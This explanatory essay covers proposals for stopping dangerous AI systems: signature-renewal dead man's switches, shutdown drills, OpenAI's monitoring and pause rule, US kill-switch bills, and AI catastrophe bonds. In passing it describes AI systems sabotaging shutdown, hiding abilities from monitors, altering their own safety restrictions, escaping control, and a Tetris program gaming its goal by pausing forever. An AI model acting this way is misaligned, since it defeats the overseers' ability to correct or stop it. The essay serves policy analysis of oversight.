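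Buterin wants a signature that works on every device or on none because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. A legal order to shut down can include exceptions, which tend to grow, but an all-or-nothing signature leaves no practical way to grant one. Inspectors could check at random that the hardware contained the trusted chip. Unlike the keys in Aguirre's scheme, a shared signature also doesn't require the signers to know who is computing what.

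Requiring all three signatures means that any one body can stop the world's large AI clusters by doing nothing. That makes a deliberate stop easy and an accidental one fairly likely. If each body had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any given week, through a strike or a broken server, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one accidental stop in a year would be

1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14%

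or about one in seven. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would fall to about 1 in 6,400, but then a single worried body could no longer stop anything.

Buterin expects the bodies to withhold their signatures if AI systems close to superintelligence begin to do things that risk catastrophe, but he doesn't say what evidence they should check in an ordinary week. In a quiet year the signing could easily become routine, and an official might automate it. The hardware would then keep running with no one checking it, like the train at Waterfall, where the driver's slumped body held the pedal down. Renewal adds much more to safety if the signers must first review evidence such as the week's incident reports.

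He argues that having the capability would burden developers little until someone used it. He also likes the inconvenience of connecting to the internet once a week, because it would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops and phones. If consumer devices were left out, between 1% and 10% of computing power would keep running. In his view, a tenfold to hundredfold cut could still decide a fast contest between people and a runaway AI system.

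Buterin concedes that the plan has "holes" and can only be temporary. He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do now, and a switch on industrial hardware would not affect AI running on laptops. He would use the time before then to strengthen the world's defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation.

### Practising the stop

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a worldwide off switch. This would become a dead man's switch if the world's chips also needed the expiring licences described in another MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

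Whoever holds the switch needs to know that it works. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. ControlAI compares these drills to the testing of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour so that it will work in a crisis.

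ControlAI's switch is mainly a set of procedures that would operate at three levels. An engineer who saw a company's model behaving dangerously could have it shut down quickly. A regulator with evidence of an emergency could stop several companies at once. National leaders could warn one another about systems above a certain amount of computing power and shut them all down together. These are kill switches, because somebody at each level has to decide to act.

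The drills would still help a renewal scheme, because a regulator could refuse to renew a company's permission until a drill had shown that the company could stop its systems on time. Ten minutes of downtime a year is worth accepting to discover problems such as nobody having the right password. But a planned drill tests only whether staff and equipment can carry out a stop. It shows little about how an AI system would behave if it were trying to avoid being stopped, and five minutes is too short to show whether a hospital could manage for a week without the service.

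### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The closest current practice to these proposals is a company rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company monitors its models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

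When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively" identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

Requiring a company to renew permission puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Without that requirement, a company under commercial pressure might not stop until everyone agrees there is a problem.

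The rule still depends on an alarm and on people to carry out the pause. OpenAI describes no automatic stop if nobody answers the page, and "expected to pause" is weaker than a requirement that an outsider could enforce. The teams could also take up to an hour in total and still meet both targets, since OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern.

The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run models in the work it covers.

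OpenAI came closer to renewed authorisation in its response to the July breach of Hugging Face. It paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether it could safely restart. Many Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August because they had not yet moved to more secure environments. During those weeks, work stayed paused by default until it had permission to restart. However, OpenAI granted that permission to itself and did not describe it as expiring.

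### The AI Kill Switch Act

American lawmakers have mostly taken a different approach. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the government order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

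The bill would cover an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company would also have to operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

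Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down completely. The secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or switching customers to an earlier version. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would qualify:

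- The system, or someone else, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Unintended behaviour by the system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

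Most of these incidents can happen before anyone is hurt, so officials would not have to wait for a disaster, but they would need to find that an incident had already taken place. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the press release for the bill, describes a broader power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the emergency clause itself does not cover a system that looks dangerous but has not been involved in an incident.

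The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would get no access to developers' servers and no kill switch of its own. The company would preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then verify compliance through audits or inspections.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million for other violations. The higher fine would ruin the smallest company covered, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But it comes to $7.3 billion a year, and a company that earned more than that from a model could be better off, on revenue alone, paying the fine and leaving the model on. The secretary could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably matter more to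 such a company than the fine.

Nothing in the bill stops a system merely because time has passed or a confirmation is missing. If officials do nothing, the model keeps running until someone decides to switch it off. An order to do so has no expiry date, so the system then stays off if officials take no further action. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the request as refused. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

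Congress could turn the bill into a dead man's switch with a fairly small change. Permission to operate a covered system would last one year, and a company would have to pass a shutdown test before each renewal. The bill already requires the secretary to revise the rules annually, but companies can keep operating if the revision is late.

A narrower gap in the bill is that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore miss the kind of event that prompted it.

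The text leaves some room for argument. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and a test that breaks into another company's computers is no longer controlled. It also defines a covered system by the cost of its computing, not by whether the public can use it, so a company that qualifies through its products might be covered for its unreleased models too. But the text doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing a $20 million daily fine would have a strong incentive to read that phrase broadly. Excluding tests does make sense, because it avoids punishing developers for looking for dangerous behaviour. A clearer exclusion would end when the system's actions reach anyone outside the test.

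On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before newly elected members take office on 3 January 2027. Otherwise the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would do so from a stronger position, because Democrats won both chambers in November and House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post.

### Other bills, and what government silence would mean

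The AI Emergency Button Act would let companies decide whether to shut down their models. The bill, backed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch that its developer controls. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried on 16 September to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, arguing that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for drug prescription analysis.

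Paul's objection is mainly about which systems such a law should cover, and the cost threshold in the House bill partly answers it. Kennedy's approach also relies on companies choosing to use the switch. It helps a company that already wants to stop a dangerous model, but one that is slow to see the danger, or afraid of losing customers, can leave the switch unused.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would cover AI development as well as finished products. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties. Such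 an order could come earlier than one under the AI Kill Switch Act, because it would be based on a risk rather than a past incident.

The bill calls a catastrophic risk imminent if it is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping the developer's control. The bill excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, the sort of exemption that Buterin designed his signatures to prevent.

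The suspension power, as WLRN describes it, is another kill switch, but the FRONTIER Act would also create much of what a renewal system needs. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed it. The government would license outside organisations to assess the largest developers. A law that let permission lapse each year could use these reports as evidence.

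A more recent bill shows why it matters what happens when a government misses a review deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government failed to finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

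Under this system, which resembles a permission requirement, a company can release its model if the agency misses the deadline, whereas a dead man's switch would block the release. The rule protects companies from an understaffed or stalling agency, which is a reasonable concern. But it could also let the models that are hardest to assess, and so most likely to overrun the deadline, reach the public without a completed review.

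| Bill | Who can stop an AI system | On what ground | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security orders, the company obeys | A covered incident has occurred | The system keeps running |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Its own judgment | The company decides |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development continues |
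| American AI Security Act | The government can hold back a release during review | Review not finished, or recommendations not carried out | The company may release the model after the deadline |

Lawmakers have political reasons to prefer a kill switch to renewed authorisation. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, both supported a kill switch in October while rejecting any slowdown. Guthrie argued that China would not stop. A kill switch suits that position because it places almost no burden on companies until someone uses it. Renewed authorisation would make every company justify its systems on a schedule, which would delay some companies even if their systems were safe. President Trump's executive order of 2 June similarly calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government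 new models, and it rules out using that framework for compulsory licensing.

The elections may change this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Both proposals would strengthen oversight, but neither would make permission expire.

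Governments could use their purchasing to try renewal on a small scale without waiting for Congress. In September Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered new safeguards for the state's purchases of AI, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. A one-year contract renewable only after a new review would be a modest form of renewed authorisation, although a lapse would end only the state's own use of the system.

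## The case for selling catastrophic AI risk to investors

A dead man's switch can stop a dangerous system, but it can't compensate people the system has already harmed, and a judgment-proof developer can't compensate them in full either. A catastrophe bond would use investors' money to help cover the shortfall. Supporters also hope that investors would charge more to cover dangerous systems than safe ones, which would give developers a reason to take care.

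The largest developers seem to want more cover than they can buy. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, from October 2026, the head of the AI insurer Testudo says the biggest AI companies would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells that much. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million.

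Bond investors have more money to put at risk. Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, a page of market statistics from a trade publication, reports $67.6 billion in catastrophe bonds outstanding in late November 2026, with $22 billion issued that year. Most of them cover natural disasters. Even if they all covered AI instead, they would pay for less than 7% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Bonds could therefore add a useful layer of cover but could not pay for the worst cases.

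### Following the money

The company that wants protection is called the sponsor. For hurricanes and earthquakes, the sponsor is usually an insurer, but the AI proposals would let a developer sponsor a bond directly. Suppose a developer wants $400 million of cover for three years and agrees to pay 12% of that sum each year, while safe investments earn 4%.

1. The developer arranges a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that exists only to run the bond.
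2. The vehicle sells $400 million of bonds to hedge funds and other professional investors.
3. A trustee keeps the $400 million as collateral, invested in safe assets that are easy to sell.
4. Each year the developer pays $48 million into the vehicle. The vehicle passes this on to the investors, along with the $16 million of interest that the collateral earns.
5. If nothing meets the trigger in three years, the investors get their $400 million back. By then the developer has paid $144 million for protection it did not need.
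6. If a disaster does meet the trigger, the trustee releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the harm, and the investors lose that money.

The investors' yearly income in step 4 therefore has two parts. *Extremal Analysis of Flooding Risk and Management* (2021) describes the same arrangement for flood bonds, whose coupon combines a risk premium with a floating amount linked to a national interest rate.

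A separate vehicle holds the money, so it is still there if the disaster ruins the developer. A big enough catastrophe might also bankrupt an ordinary insurer, but the bond's collateral already covers its full limit. Medina and Wei (2026), in *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk*, count this among the main attractions of catastrophe bonds, along with the chance to fix the price of protection for several years.

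Full collateral is also expensive. An insurer can back many unrelated policies with the same dollar, because it doesn't expect all its customers to claim at once. Bond investors must set aside a dollar for every dollar of cover. Trout and colleagues think this is why catastrophe bonds remain a minor source of cover in other markets, such as cyber insurance, where they make up only about 0.5% of the market.

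A bond also needs a rule for how much to pay. Many cover a layer of losses. Payment begins when losses pass an attachment point, *d*, and stops when the bond has paid out its full size, *w*. If total losses are *X*, the payout is

min(max(X − d, 0), w)

If the developer's $400 million bond attaches at $1 billion, it pays nothing for losses of $900 million, $100 million for losses of $1.1 billion and the full $400 million for losses of $1.4 billion or more.

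Early catastrophe bonds often paid everything or nothing. If all $400 million were released only when losses reached $1 billion, a disagreement over the last $1 million of losses could decide who kept the whole sum. Medina and Wei call this a cliff effect and warn that it encourages expensive disputes. They prove that the sliding payout above is best for the sponsor under a wide range of risk measures, provided the payout never rises faster than the loss. Otherwise, a sponsor paid more than a dollar for each extra dollar of loss would profit from making the loss look bigger. Recent World Bank bonds for Mexico and Chile use stepped or sliding payouts.

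Designers of AI catastrophe bonds have an additional reason to avoid payouts that jump at a threshold. An insurer can't change a hurricane's wind speed, but an AI developer holds most of the records showing what its system did and how much harm followed, so it could influence whether the threshold appears to have been met.

### Deciding when the bond pays

The most detailed proposal for AI is in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Daniel Reti, who runs a startup that measures AI risk, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies liability for AI catastrophes. The paper compares three kinds of trigger.

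A court trigger releases the money when a judge or jury awards damages against the developer. It pays only for harm that a court has examined, so the payout should match what the developer owes. But a lawsuit over a major disaster could easily outlast a three-year bond. Until it ended, victims would go unpaid and investors would not know whether they would get their principal back.

A parametric trigger depends on a measurable event. For an earthquake, this might be a magnitude above 7, which seismologists can confirm within hours. Reti and Weil's example for AI is a system that gains access on its own to resources above a certain threshold. Payouts could then be quick if everyone agreed on what to measure. A commenter on the article asked what would count as control if money sat in an account under a human's name and that human was doing what the AI wanted.

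An industry-loss trigger releases the money when AI-related losses across all companies pass an agreed total. Nobody has to prove which developer was at fault, but one careless company could cause a payout from a bond that its more careful rivals helped fund. Someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. If criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and then attack it by hand, an estimator might count all the damage, some of it or none.

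*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* identifies a deeper difficulty with copying the triggers used for natural disasters. A hurricane begins outside the insurance market, and physical measurements of its severity roughly track the damage. When an AI model fails, there may be no outside event and no obvious scale of severity. For example, a provider could withdraw a faulty model for a day at little cost to anyone, or leave it running while customers made thousands of expensive mistakes.

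In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) illustrate basis risk, the possibility that a measurement and a loss diverge, with the outage caused by a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike. They still thought that society-wide AI incidents might prompt investors and insurers to create a catastrophe bond market.

Reti and Weil favour combining triggers at first. A specified technical failure would move the collateral into escrow, where neither side could touch it, and a court would later decide whether the developer was liable. This would keep the money available even if the bond's term ended before the trial did. But victims would not get money any sooner than with a court trigger, and the parties would still need to agree on which technical failures counted.

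They expect buyers and sellers to find out by experiment which trigger works best. This is reasonable for small bonds covering moderate disasters. For the largest disasters, buyers and sellers might discover that a trigger was badly chosen only when the bond failed to pay out.

### A coupon that follows a safety score

Reti and Weil want the bonds to make disasters less likely as well as pay for them. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to an independent safety score called the Catastrophic Risk Index. Assessors would examine the developer's safeguards and controls, much as credit-rating agencies examine a borrower's finances. A developer that improved its score would pay less.

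No such index exists yet. Reti and Weil point out that METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI safety institute already do some of the testing it would need, checking models for dangerous capabilities or signs that they might act against their users' wishes. An industry group or standards body could combine the results into a single score. Developers would have to publish more about their risks and admit outside auditors before anyone would buy their bonds, which Reti and Weil consider a benefit in itself.

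To estimate the cost, they assume an expected loss of 2%, meaning that investors would lose an average of 2% of their principal each year. They acknowledge that the real probability is highly uncertain. Investors also want a reward for taking the risk, which Reti and Weil express as a multiple of the expected loss. They put past multiples at roughly 2 to 5 and assume 4 to 6 for AI, because investors charge more for new and poorly understood dangers. The developer's yearly payment is then

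expected loss + multiple × expected loss

At the low end this gives

2% + 4 × 2% = 10%

and at the high end

2% + 6 × 2% = 14%

Reti and Weil add the multiple to the expected loss, so the full payment is five to seven times that loss. If investors instead demanded four to six times the expected loss in total, the payment would be 8–12%.

Next they suppose that five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million together. The cover this could support is the total premium divided by the rate:

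$50 million ÷ 14% ≈ $357 million

$50 million ÷ 10% = $500 million

This is why they give a range of $350–500 million. With stronger investor confidence, more participating companies and legal requirements, they think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years. At the same rates, ten times as much cover would cost about $500 million a year.

The protection is expensive because, on these assumptions, the bond would pay out an average of $7–10 million a year in return for $50 million in premiums. Most of the difference compensates investors for the chance that the 2% estimate is wrong, and an investor who trusted the estimate would accept a far lower coupon. Investors would break even on average if the true expected loss equaled the coupon, whether that was 10% or 14%.

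A high multiple does strengthen the incentive to be careful, as long as the coupon keeps up with the danger. Suppose all five developers improved their safety enough to halve the expected loss to 1%, and investors kept the same multiple. The total premium would fall by $25 million a year. Companies that were certain to pay in full for a $2.5 billion disaster would gain exactly that much from the same improvement, because

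1% × $2.5 billion = $25 million

The bond could therefore give developers as strong an incentive as liability for a disaster five to seven times as large as its cover. But that incentive comes to $5 million each when split between five companies, while Reti and Weil say that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. They suggest that regulators could make a minimum amount of cover a condition of a licence, as governments do for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. The minimum would probably have to be many times their opening figure to matter.

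Their estimate also leaves open whether the five companies would share one pool of collateral. If they did, a disaster at one company could use up the full $500 million and leave the other four without cover. With separate bonds, each company's $10 million would buy only about $71–100 million of cover. For comparison, Trout and colleagues describe an American scheme for nuclear accidents in which ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million and the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more.

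### When the stock market falls too

Investors like natural catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. A fund that loses money on a Florida storm will probably not lose money on its shares the same week. AI bonds would lack this advantage. Reti and Weil acknowledge that a disaster bad enough to cause a payout would probably also lower AI companies' share prices, so investors would lose money on both the bonds and the shares.

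This overlap is now large. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, between the release of ChatGPT and the time of their report. An ordinary pension fund is already heavily exposed to AI and would want a higher coupon to take on more of the same risk.

Reti and Weil see an opportunity for professional traders, who could buy AI catastrophe bonds and bet against technology shares at the same time. If a disaster happened, a fund's gains on the falling shares would offset its loss on the bonds. But the fund would lose money on that bet whenever the shares rose, which they might do for years before any disaster. The coupon would have to cover those losses as well, and Reti and Weil do not allow for them separately in their 10–14% figure.

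They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. They may be right, but investors could equally be put off by an unclear trigger, by the overlap with their shares, or by the work of understanding a new product. Trout and colleagues stress how much less outsiders know than developers, and conclude that bonds can't replace safety standards, insurers' assessments and audits. Weil is one of that report's many listed authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim.

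### How danger becomes a price

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) uses a short economic model to connect the danger of an AI system to the return that investors would demand. In the model, an investor has one dollar and must put all of it into either a safe asset or an AI risk bond. The safe asset pays back *r* dollars, so *r* = 1.04 means a 4% return. The bond has a probability *p* of being triggered, and it pays back nothing if that happens and *R* dollars if it doesn't.

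The investor dislikes risk. The model represents this by giving wealth *w* a utility, or value to the investor, of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

where *a* measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A payoff of zero has zero utility, so the bond's average utility is the chance of getting paid, 1 − *p*, times the utility of receiving *R*.

If the bond looked better than the safe asset, investors would rush to buy it and the issuer could offer a lower return. If it looked worse, nobody would buy it until the return rose. The market therefore settles where investors are indifferent:

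(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* and rearranging gives

e^(−aR) = (e^(−ar) − p) ÷ (1 − p)

Taking logarithms then gives the return the bond must offer:

R = (1/a) · ln[(1 − p) ÷ (e^(−ar) − p)]

This has an answer only if *p* is less than e^(−ar), which is about 35% when *a* = 1 and *r* = 1.04. At or above that limit, no return is high enough to make up for the chance of losing everything, because the investor's utility can never exceed 1, however rich they become.

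The table uses those values. Its last column gives the premium for an investor who cares only about the average return, for whom *R* is *r* ÷ (1 − *p*).

| Chance of trigger | Required return *R* | Premium over the safe asset | Premium if the investor ignores risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.078 | 3.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 5% | 1.141 | 10.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 10% | 1.267 | 22.7 points | 11.6 points |
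| 20% | 1.651 | 61.1 points | 26.0 points |

The issuer of a $400 million bond would therefore pay investors about $15 million a year above the safe return if they thought the chance of a payout was 2%, and about $40 million if they thought it was 5%.

These premiums depend heavily on *a*, which Papyshev and colleagues do not estimate from data. Reti and Weil suggest a premium of 10 to 14 points. With a 2% chance of a payout, *a* would have to be about 2.3 to produce a premium of 10 points and about 2.7 to produce 14. Investors that cautious would refuse the bond at any price if the chance of a payout rose above roughly 6–9%.

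### Safer systems and better-understood systems

The probability *p* comes from investors' beliefs about the system's overall impact, which can be good or bad. The model describes these beliefs with a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Let *μ* be the impact investors expect on average, *s* the spread of their beliefs around it, and *τ* the level of harm at which the bond pays. Then

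p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

The required return rises whenever *p* does. Calculus confirms this, since the slope of *R* with respect to *p* is

(1 − e^(−ar)) ÷ [a(1 − p)(e^(−ar) − p)]

and every term is positive as long as *p* stays below its limit. Both of the model's main results follow.

Proposition 1 is that *R*, the return investors accept, falls as *μ*, the outcome they expect from a system, rises. A higher *μ* moves the whole curve away from the trigger and makes a payout less likely. Papyshev and colleagues conclude that the market would reward a developer for managing its risks well.

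Proposition 2 is that *R* rises with *s* if and only if *τ* is below *μ*. This is the normal case, where investors expect the system to do better than the trigger. A wider spread of beliefs then puts more of the curve below the trigger. Suppose *μ* is 3.9 units above *τ*. If *s* is 1, the chance of a payout is about 2%. If *s* is 1.32, the chance is about 5%, and the required return rises from 1.078 to 1.141 even though investors expect the same average outcome. A developer could therefore cut its costs without changing its system, by explaining it better.

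If investors instead expected an outcome worse than the trigger level, greater certainty would make a payout more likely, so they would demand a higher return. Papyshev and colleagues consider this case unimportant because such a system would probably be banned or boycotted.

### What the model leaves out

The equations in Papyshev and colleagues' paper are correct, but they show only how investors' beliefs affect the price of a bond, not whether those beliefs are right. If investors wrongly think a dangerous system is safe, its developer will pay a low premium. The equations therefore don't support the paper's suggestion that markets can govern AI risk by themselves.

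The developer also makes no choices in the model. In Shavell's model of a firm that might cause an accident, the firm decides how much to spend on care. A similar step for these bonds would have a developer with *W* dollars of cover choose the spending on care, *x*, that makes this total as small as possible:

x + [R(p(x)) − r] · W

With *W* at $400 million and the values in the table, convincing investors that the chance of a payout had fallen from 5% to 2% would save about $25 million a year. A developer interested only in money would spend up to that amount to convince them, and might find a favourable presentation cheaper than better safeguards. The model leaves out this choice, so it can't be used to estimate how much the bonds would improve safety.

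The investors' money stays in escrow, so the developer can't spend it on chips or staff. The premium is therefore a payment for protection, though Papyshev and colleagues describe a lower *R* as cheaper financing for responsible developers. A company that dislikes the price can raise money in the usual way and issue no AI risk bond, unless a law, a customer or a lender requires one.

The paper's view of triggers also conflicts with its own equations. It would let each developer decide what its bond covers, on the theory that investors will demand a higher return if the trigger is too narrow. In the model, a narrower trigger means a lower *τ*, a smaller chance of a payout and therefore a lower return. Real investors might demand a higher return for a vague trigger, because they can't tell when they would lose their money. But they have no such reason to object to a trigger so narrow that victims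 would almost never be paid, so somebody else would have to insist on useful cover.

Another problem is that the curve shifts as a whole, so anything that raises a system's average benefit also makes disaster less likely. An AI system could cure diseases and still be just as likely to escape its developer's control, but the model can't represent such a system without changing *s*. Proposition 2 also assumes that better disclosure narrows investors' beliefs without making them more pessimistic. A developer that discovered a serious flaw might have to pay a higher coupon after reporting it, which is why outside audits would matter.

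Under the proposal, auditors would rate each developer on whether it followed the best available methods for understanding and controlling its systems. Papyshev and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors could not foresee unpredictable events. To discourage flattering ratings, a neutral body could assign auditors in rotation, forbid them to sell advice to the companies they rated, and have other experts review a random sample of their reports. These protections are sensible, but a developer could follow the best available methods and still produce a dangerous system, and nobody yet knows how closely the rating would track the probability of a payout.

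### Today's harms or tomorrow's catastrophes

The two proposals would insure different events. Reti and Weil have in mind disasters such as an AI-led cyberattack that severely damages the power grid. Papyshev and colleagues set aside the debate over human extinction and focus on what they call rogue behaviour by current systems. This includes exploiting a loophole in instructions, as when a program built to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. It also includes a chatbot confidently making false statements where accuracy matters.

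| | Reti and Weil | Papyshev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Rare, large disasters | Unpredictable misbehaviour by current systems |
| Who chooses the trigger | The market, after experiments with standard types | Each developer, before it sells the bond |
| What changes the price | A surcharge based on a safety index | Investors' beliefs, informed by auditors' ratings |
| Estimated price | 10–14% of the cover a year | None, only a formula |

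Papyshev and colleagues choose examples that fit catastrophe bonds poorly. In one, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 after its Gemini chatbot wrongly identified a man as the owner of a betting site. Insurers can cover small, frequent harms most easily, because they can pool many of them and learn their average cost. A bond would make more sense if one flaw in a popular model produced thousands of such claims at once. Papyshev and colleagues do leave predictable incidents to insurers and reserve bonds for rarer, unforeseen ones.

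They also ask what a developer gains from a bond that it could not get by setting aside its own money. Each bond covers only one developer, so it does not pool risk. They answer that the money is certain to be there when an ordinary insurer might have failed. A developer's own cash in escrow would be just as certain, so the remaining advantage is that investors bear the loss. This helps a company that lacks enough cash, but it also means the coupon must change with the level of danger if the developer is to stay careful.

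Concentrating on large disasters makes Reti and Weil's idea better suited to bonds, but it makes the trigger even harder to apply. One commenter on their article objected that the catastrophes people fear most would leave no courts, measurements or industry. For disasters on that scale, Reti and Weil rely on prevention. They expect the financial incentive to improve safety to make extinction-level disasters less likely too, much as Trout does for insurance.

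### What investors have bought so far

No bond covering harm from the behaviour of AI systems is publicly known, although one may have been sold privately. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* ranks six ways of covering the failure of a major AI provider by how soon they are likely to appear, and places catastrophe bonds fifth, ahead only of a government guarantee. Contracts between AI providers and their customers, and pools formed by companies with similar risks, would come sooner because they require less agreement about what triggers a payout.

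Some AI-related bonds cover other dangers. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reported in April 2026 that insurers were considering bonds that would provide up to $1 billion of cover for a data centre or group of data centres. The bonds would mainly insure the buildings against earthquakes and hurricanes, so an AI model running inside could cause a disaster elsewhere without triggering a payout.

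Existing cyber catastrophe bonds come closer, because an attack might qualify whether a person or an AI system carried it out. In July 2026, investors were worrying about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* relayed the investment manager Man Group's view that these bonds could withstand the disruption. The bonds pay only when losses from a single event reach a high threshold, called the attachment point. Investors would therefore lose nothing from a thousand separate $1 million attacks, even if the same AI model had made all of them possible. This leaves a gap in cover for the companies under attack.

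Terrorism bonds offer some evidence that investors will accept risks caused by people. Public or industry-wide terrorism insurance pools in Britain and France have already used catastrophe bonds. In mid-2026 the insurer AXA XL sponsored a $67.5 million bond that Artemis identified as the first to cover terrorism in the United States. Investors receive 6% a year for the risk, roughly half of what Reti and Weil expect for AI, but the bond also covers American storms, which are much easier to model. It uses an industry-loss trigger. Although insurers already had a working definition of a terrorist attack and a way to add up the claims, American terrorism cover took almost 25 years after the attacks of September 2001 to reach bond investors.

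## The case for making developers put up their own money

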